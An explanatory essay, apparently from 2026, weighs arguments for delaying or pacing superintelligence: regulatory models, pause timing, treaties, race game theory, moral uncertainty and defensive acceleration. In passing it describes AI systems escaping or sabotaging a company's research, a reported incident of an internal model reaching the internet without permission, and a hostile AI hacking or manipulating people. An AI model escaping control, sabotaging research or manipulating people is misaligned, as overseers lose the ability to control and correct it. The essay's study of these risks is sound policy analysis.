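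Critics say this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six models away from losing control. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity an extra 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop. He also thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whether or not its competitors do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks small.

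Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

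*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several options for rules within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule could reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Another could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after they finish training it.

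Their preferred long-term option is to limit the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors, for example by requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month. Even under this limit, if three companies each used their whole allowance, the total risk would reach 30 percent within a year. Assessors would also have to measure the risk, which nobody yet knows how to do.

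A delay does not make the outcome safer by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step (Fortune, 2026). He also wanted outsiders to be able to verify slowdowns and companies to use the time to put in place preventative controls, which "still seem to be missing".

### Is safety research working?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's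 methods would detect a higher risk.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that safety research is succeeding, since the models may be too weak to cause one. If so, the risk will rise as they improve.

In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. They were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If safety research did not speed up too, researchers would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. Halving the pace of development would then only give them back the time they had in 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this automation will speed up AI development or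 how dangerous it will be.

Some results are also encouraging. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training carries over to situations very different from those in the training. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. When they instead trained on cases much like the test, the model did better on the test but no better on separate audits.

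Amodei hopes more time would produce discoveries like this. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The successful experiments also used older models, and they do not show how much a month of such work lowers the chance of catastrophe.

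### What could a regulator promise?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has studied what regulators can promise without knowing that number. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that each level of capability will arrive at most a year later than it would have at full speed, since a rival might need about a year to catch up.

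Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, and they are judgments rather than measurements. At full speed, AI development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The estimated chance of permanently losing control of AI in that time is 75 percent, and three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. Companies are assumed to use 50 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research, and 45 percent to serve customers.

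In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that also protects later, more capable models. The AI Futures Project guesses that strict limits on risk, which would use up about a year of the lead, could cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan calculates that for a year's pause to achieve this, each month of safety research, at its usual share of computing power, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. He uses this rate as a benchmark.

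Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on a few steps of arithmetic:

1. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety work, the final AI systems would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet it, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. At the benchmark rate, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
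3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the benchmark, even 30 months is not enough, and no rule can keep both promises.

Meeting this minimum is not enough, because companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Gan therefore proposes that they *learn, then replay*. For the first year, they would use all their computing power for safety research and make no progress on capabilities. Meanwhile, computing power would quadruple, so they could then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of half. They would keep using the other seven-eighths for safety research.

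Under this plan, both promises hold if research is at least 69 percent as productive as the benchmark. At benchmark productivity, the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At 69 percent of the benchmark, the risk under the plan is 8 percent.

The delay would deprive customers of 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is this small only because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later. Few companies could survive two and a half years without customers, and medical researchers would go without AI systems they might have used in that time to look for cures.

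Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services lost under the plan. If regulators could rule out anything below the benchmark, companies could spend 7.5 months learning and then divide their computing power between safety, development and customers. This would reduce services over five years by 4.1 percent, though services in the first two years would still fall by about half. The risk would be 8 percent.

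But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as the benchmark, staying below the ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. In that case, reserving computing power for customers and safety research would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do their AI research with older models would raise it by 16.8.

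A short delay can still be worthwhile when safety research is much too unproductive for a regulator to guarantee that the risk will be below a strict ceiling by a fixed date. Suppose the risk at full speed is 10 percent, closer to what surveys of AI researchers find, and people pause for a year while safety research continues at its usual level. By Gan's formula, research only about a tenth as productive as the benchmark would lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, enough to offset the deaths of everyone who could have been saved that year.

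### Pausing early or late

Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launch. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning. Pausing for a year then, and giving the computing power for capabilities research to safety instead, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. After about 16 months of full-speed development, a pause tends to raise the risk, because the latest system is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

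Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they assume the danger begins at different points. Bostrom treats the system as harmless until people launch it. Gan considers a capable system dangerous as soon as a company operates it, since it could escape or sabotage the company's research before any public release. Gan's assumption looks more realistic after the September incident at OpenAI, in which an internal model reached the internet without permission.

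Bostrom has a good reason for waiting, though, because researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones. Gan tests this by supposing that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and that half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. The best time to pause moves to about nine months in, which is halfway through and still well before the systems are most dangerous. Pausing at that point lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

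### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who stops. A leading developer can stop alone and use up its lead, a government can impose a moratorium on its own companies, or many countries can agree on a prohibition. A pause that covers more actors can last longer but needs more enforcement.

A company that stops alone has only a few months before less careful competitors may overtake it. Even a pause that short could help if the company used the time to find and publish a safety method that others could copy.

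A national moratorium lasts longer, but researchers may move abroad or continue in secret. If the law exempts national security, work may also shift to the armed forces, which are more secretive and more interested in weapons. The public could then believe that development had stopped while the most dangerous work continued. A moratorium without a military exemption would avoid this, but governments may be unwilling to restrict their own armed forces.

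One worry about international prohibitions is that unused computing power builds up. If companies keep making better chips while nobody may train better AI, lifting the ban could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, and society would have had no time to get used to intermediate systems. But in Gan's scenario, an early one-year pause lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies have more computing power afterward and spend less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that catching up quickly does not make each advance riskier.

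A ban could also become permanent. Officials might never agree that superintelligence was safe, or people might get used to living without it. Setting an end date would prevent this, but the ban might then end before researchers had learned how to make superintelligence safe. As a compromise, the ban could lapse unless governments voted to renew it, so that they had to keep justifying it.

Bostrom's remaining worry is that enforcement could be oppressive. Inspecting a few hundred large data centers requires no more surveillance of ordinary people than inspecting nuclear plants does. But as researchers find ways to build capable AI with fewer chips, inspectors would have to monitor smaller computers, and perhaps the research itself. A ban may therefore need to become more intrusive the longer it lasts, which is a reason to use its early years well.

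In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, which would let governments speed up or slow down AI development depending on how well society was coping. However, he warns that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers may hurriedly adopt a flawed version if experts do not work out a better one first.

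### The argument for racing

The most common objection to delay is that China would take the lead. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a country that stopped might end up under a rival's rule and still face the danger from AI. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.

The lead might shrink more slowly than that suggests. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, and can also steal American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

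In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a country's interest. They think it would make nuclear war and other catastrophes more likely and leave too little time for safety research, and that winning might not bring lasting dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop the argument, warning that a country that starts a race may lose it, cause a war or lose control of its own AI.

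War could break out because AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides might expect to win. A country might also strike first because it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, countries would have less to gain from winning the AI race and less to fear from losing it.

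The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces, but a system that powerful would threaten its builders as much as their enemies if they lost control of it. The builders would be most likely to lose control if the system's abilities grew very suddenly, which is also the kind of growth that would give the winner a decisive lead.

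These are strong arguments against trying to go faster, but weaker arguments for a country stopping alone. Someone who expects both sides to lose a race can still prefer a careful American company to a careless Chinese one. Much depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues report that a critic of the moratorium cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments.

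### When would two countries both stop?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a moratorium would be in both countries' interests. In their model, each country can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, with no risk. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

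In a simplified version with invented numbers, two countries are evenly matched, but one that races while the other pauses has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the winner raced, its AI has a 15 percent chance of ruining both countries. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser.

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe victory is | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Likely result |
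|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Race | Race | Both race |
| 2 to 22 times | Pause | Race | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| More than 22 times | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

Many people would consider human extinction well over twice as bad as a national victory is good, and perhaps over 22 times as bad. But a government that thinks its own AI will be safe may race however great the actual danger is. Roussel and colleagues see signs that concern is rising, including the 2023 letter and opinion polls.

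Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is well ahead, the leader may pause out of caution while the other races to overtake it. A moratorium is easier to sustain if the winner would gain less, or if neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible. Progress in AI reduces that doubt, so waiting to negotiate could make agreement harder even as the danger becomes more obvious.

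In the middle row of the table, both countries are better off with a moratorium, but neither will keep to it without good evidence that the other is doing the same. A treaty would have to provide that evidence.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better AI algorithms. Researchers at their institute drafted a treaty along these lines in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a certain size, and inspectors would track the specialized chips that such runs need. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

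Chips are the most promising thing to control, because only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centers are hard to hide. Research is much harder to control, since a better algorithm may be only a few pages long. The treaty's drafters believe it would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it immediately, but they acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

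The treaty would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take a very long time. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. Since those geniuses would first have to grow up, the delay would presumably last decades.

Whether so long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who counts only people now alive and puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a delay of at most 13 years, even if it would remove the risk completely, given the earlier break-even figure of 0.75 percentage points a year. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 is just within that limit if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028. A 30-year ban would have to lower the risk by more than 22 percentage points, so only someone who thinks the risk is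 at least that high could justify it on these terms.

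## How should one choose when the moral views disagree?

Few people are certain that only those now alive matter morally, or that every possible future person does. Someone who finds both views plausible must still decide whether to support a delay. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. More research on AI would not remove it, because two people can agree on every fact about a launch and still disagree about whose lives matter.

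Suppose an official has to vote on a one-year delay that would result in 62 million deaths, the most that an earlier singularity could prevent in a year, but would lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. In expectation, the lower risk saves about 41 million of the people now alive, so on the person-affecting view the delay is a mistake, with a net loss of just over 20 million lives. On the impersonal view the delay is clearly right, because if the future could hold 10^16 lives, as in Bostrom's 2013 estimate, the lower risk saves 50 trillion of them in expectation. The official is 60 percent confident in the person-affecting view and 40 percent confident in the impersonal one.

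### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method is to act on whichever view one thinks most likely to be true, so the official would vote against the delay. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this *My Favourite Theory*. It is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on different views.

They also describe a case in which it goes badly wrong. Someone is 90 percent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, but divides this confidence equally among ten versions and gives the other 10 percent to egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. Each version of utilitarianism gets 9 percent, so egoism is the favorite, and the person should act selfishly even if all ten versions forbid it. Something similar could happen to the official if she divided her 60 percent equally among three person-affecting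 views that disagree about how to weigh the old against the young. The impersonal view would then be her favorite, and she would have to support a delay that she is 60 percent sure is wrong.

She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever views support it. That amounts to a majority vote, which speed wins by 60 to 40. But the vote would come out the same if the delay led to one death among present people instead of 20 million, and it is hard to trust a method that ignores such differences with a decision about extinction.

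The philosopher Johan Gustafsson once defended a version of My Favourite Theory. He later argued, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that the method can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every moral view they find at all plausible. The same is true of choosing the option most likely to be right.

### Multiplying by the stakes

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that people should take the stakes into account whenever they can. An option's *choice-worthiness* is how strongly a moral view supports it. For each option, a person multiplies its choice-worthiness under each view by their confidence in that view and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

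The official has 60 percent confidence in the person-affecting view, on which delay loses 20 million lives, and 40 percent in the impersonal view, on which it gains 50 trillion. Weighted by her confidence, the loss is about 12 million lives and the gain is 20 trillion, more than a million times as large. She would have to support the delay even if she were 99.9999 percent sure that only people now alive count.

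The charge of fanaticism applies here too, because a view that someone considers almost certainly false can still determine what they do if the stakes under it are high enough. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even unintentionally, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gave this theory very little credence might still have to let it dominate their decisions.

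The charge is much weaker against the official herself, since her 40 percent confidence is substantial. Her result also does not depend on the future population being astronomically large. *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good* lists estimates of how many lives preventing extinction would save, from the 8 billion people now alive to well over 10^46, including digital people. The table shows how confident she must be in the impersonal view for delay to have the higher expected value.

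| Lives that extinction would end or prevent | Confidence in the impersonal view needed to favor delay |
|---|---|
| 38 billion (everyone now alive, and up to 30 billion more births) | 14% |
| 80 billion (the next ten generations) | 6% |
| 10^16 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 6 × 10^17 (an estimate of how many people could ever be born) | 1 in 150 million |
| 10^46 | 1 in 2.4 × 10^36 |

The official should favor delay in every row, including the first, where nobody could call her fanatical. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the person-affecting view should favor delay only if the future is larger than ten generations.

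### Attempts to find a common scale

All these calculations assume that saving one present life is worth the same on both views, and it is unclear what would make that true. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gives a simpler case. Total utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, and average utilitarians care about happiness per person. Suppose an action raises total happiness by 5 units but lowers average happiness by 2. Someone who is unsure which theory is right has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss.

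One proposal is to rescale each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The trillions then no longer affect the result. For the official, speed scores 0.6 and delay 0.4, so she votes for speed.

But rescaling makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a 50-year ban that would cost 3.1 billion lives and lower the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. On the person-affecting view, a one-year delay now scores 0.99, almost as high as no delay, because the ban is so much worse. On the impersonal view, the delay scores 0.5 because it achieves half as much as the ban. The combined scores are 0.8 for the delay, 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for the ban. The official should therefore switch from speed to delay, even though the only change is the addition of a ban that she would reject.

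Newberry and Ord report that one investigation found equalizing variance, a measure of how widely each view's scores are spread, to be the most promising way to rescale views. They warn that rescaling can still conflict with principles of rational choice, and Gustafsson's problem affects this method too. In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend maximizing expected choice-worthiness. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) argues that this quantity is undefined, on very modest assumptions about what a moral theory is. It also argues that any method of deciding under moral uncertainty must produce some pathological results. If so, one absurd case is not enough to rule a method out, and it makes sense to ask how each method handles the decisions people actually face.

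### A parliament of moral views

In the same 2009 post, Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person choosing does what the parliament decides. Bostrom developed the idea with Ord and called it a kind of metaphor rather than an exact theory.

The official's parliament would have 60 person-affecting delegates and 40 impersonal ones. If they just voted, the 60 would win every time. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of being chosen, which gives the majority a reason to compromise. In reality the option with the most votes wins, so the official never does something that hardly any delegates supported.

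Suppose a better-planned delay of six months would lower the risk by 0.35 percentage points. The delay would result in 31 million deaths and would save, on average, 29 million of the people now alive.

| Plan | Net effect on people now alive | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | None |
| One-year delay | 20 million lives lost | 0.5 percentage points |
| No agreement (60% chance of no delay, 40% chance of a one-year delay) | 8 million lives lost on average | 0.2 percentage points on average |
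| Six-month delay | 2 million lives lost | 0.35 percentage points |

Both groups would prefer the six-month delay to risking a vote without an agreement, and neither has to know how its losses compare with the other's. An official who maximized expected value would instead insist on the full year, because the additional 0.15 percentage points are worth 15 trillion future lives. Newberry and Ord argue that maximizing tends to select extreme options like this one, even when a compromise would be fairly good on every view.

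In their example, Kira is ordering dinner. She is 40 percent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of pigs matters too but not that of clams, 10 percent that all animals count, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong. The view she finds most likely favors pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. Her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would choose first but none strongly opposes.

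Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Bostrom imagines someone who is 90 percent confident in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. This person would live selfishly but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede almost every other issue to secure that donation.

A parliament that compared options two at a time could fail to settle on any of them. Suppose a third of the delegates prefer an immediate launch to a short pause, and a short pause to a long ban. Another third like the pause best and the launch least. The rest like the ban best and the pause least, because they think a short pause would let people die without making anyone safer. Two-thirds then prefer launching to pausing, two-thirds prefer pausing to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to launching. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect.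 Considering all of life's decisions together would avoid the worst effects, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to.

Bostrom has also used the idea to defend his 2026 paper, suggesting that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a moral parliament. Haggstrom had found the paper's focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, given his influence on longtermism. One reader joked that a faction of Bostrom's parliament seemed to have staged a coup, since cooperative delegates would have added a few sentences to reduce the risk of the paper being misused. If the person-affecting view is only one caucus, the launch dates in Bostrom's tables are a starting point, and someone who gives the other views any weight should usually choose a later date.

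### Barnett's weighing

Barnett also gives weight to both perspectives but reaches the opposite conclusion from the official who maximizes expected value. He thinks the interests of people now alive make a strong case for acceleration. When he considers all sentient beings over the long run, he finds the arguments for delay weak and very uncertain, because we know so little about which actions today will make the world better in millions of years. He concludes that the clear benefit to people now alive outweighs the speculative benefit of delay, and that accelerating AI is morally acceptable if developers take adequate safety measures. He accepts that this argument will not persuade anyone who gives almost no weight to people alive today.

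Uncertainty about the far future does not make its expected value zero. Suppose an AI civilization would on average replace 99.99 percent of the value that human extinction destroyed. Out of 10^16 future lives, the equivalent of a trillion would still be at stake. Half a percentage point of that is 5 billion lives, so the official's calculation would still favor delay. Barnett must therefore either argue that the reasons for and against delay balance almost perfectly or refuse to let such multiplication decide. He prefers to refuse, since he thinks that anyone who takes such calculations very seriously will lose touch with practical considerations, and people who dislike fanaticism will sympathize.

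However, it is less clear than Barnett suggests that people now alive would lose from a delay. In the official's example, they lose because the delay lowers the risk by only 0.5 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by 0.8 points, they would gain, and both views would support the delay. Nobody can measure the effect of a delay that precisely, so Barnett's weighing depends on his belief that a pause would do little for safety.

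### Protection before power

People who disagree about when the singularity should happen may still agree on which technologies should come first. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Someone who counts only people now alive can support the protective half without hesitation, because better vaccines and narrow medical AI would save many of them whenever superintelligence arrived. On an impersonal view, there is also the advantage that if war and pandemics become less likely to destroy humanity in the meantime, people can wait longer for a safe launch. Tomasik supports a version of the idea to prevent suffering.

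Slowing dangerous AI would lead to more deaths if only a superintelligence could cure ageing in time to save people who are now old. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to those people might oppose the delay. Other critics do not trust any authority to decide which technologies are dangerous.

The plan could also fail because the same knowledge often serves both purposes. An AI that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines may also be able to design worse viruses. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety, but it also makes the product more valuable, which could attract investment and bring superintelligence closer.

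### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a version of differential development that is also meant to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. In *My techno-optimism*, a response to Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying technology by even ten years can do enormous harm. But he argued that the direction of progress also matters, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right direction. When he asked his followers on three platforms what they would do with a technology too dangerous to release to everyone, they overwhelmingly preferred delaying it ten years to letting one group monopolize it.

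*Defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, without relying on a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers can detect the new virus in a single breath, and ordinary medical facilities can make a vaccine from published instructions. Air filters have already slowed the spread so much that the disease disappears once 60 percent of people wear masks and stay home when their testers detect the virus. A hostile AI might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he would prepare for it in much the same way, with secure software, better protection from disease, and tools that help people judge what is true.

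These defenses appeal to people with very different moral views because they protect both people alive now and later generations. They do not require anyone to consent to a gamble, and they suit those who fear a dictatorship as much as a rogue machine. People who prioritize preventing suffering have more reason to object, because secure software would not help digital workers in pain, and spreading power widely might leave several superintelligent systems able to threaten one another.

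Buterin finds especially compelling the criticism that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people will not have time to build all these defenses, so they must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to encourage them to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own armed forces.

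Buterin admits that both measures are stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Defensive acceleration would fail if the defenses were not ready by then, or if a superintelligence found an attack nobody had prepared for. It could also fail because of ordinary incentives. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that people would have to keep building only defensive technologies, and keep admiring those who do, perhaps for centuries after the movement's founders have died.

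### A short pause late in development

Bostrom's plan to hurry toward a highly capable system and then pause before launching it looks like a natural compromise. People now alive would get cures fairly soon, and researchers would have time to study a system that could kill everyone. An impersonal view also supports this pause, but holds that it should continue as long as it improves humanity's chances.

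Scott Alexander has defended a version called Plan C. As Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously would race as far ahead as possible, then pause together just before their systems became truly dangerous and put all their effort into safety. They would release an aligned AI at the last possible moment before less careful companies caught up.

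Buterin objects that other people could adopt this plan with equal confidence in their own good intentions. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. If several companies each decide they are the responsible ones, they all race, and none has the lead the plan requires. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports a further objection, that most people outside the winning company's country might have no enforceable claim to the benefits. This should trouble anyone with a person-affecting view, because most people now alive have little reason to accept the risk if a cure never reaches them.

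Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, makes the more basic objection that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and says that anyone who continues needs a very good reason. He notes that Alexander also supports a global pause, so the two differ less in practice than they seem to, mainly over what people inside AI companies should do if there is no pause.

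A late pause that applied to every company would avoid Buterin's objection about racing, and the chips he proposed could enforce such a pause. But according to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026), by November Buterin considered it hopeless to try to slow AI.

The plan fails if the pause never comes. In Bostrom's example of a system five years away, hurrying gains very little even if a pause follows, and it loses a lot if none does. His figures imply that, if hurrying doesn't change the chance of a pause, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 95 percent, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. A company with a lead of a few months can hardly promise a pause with that much certainty.
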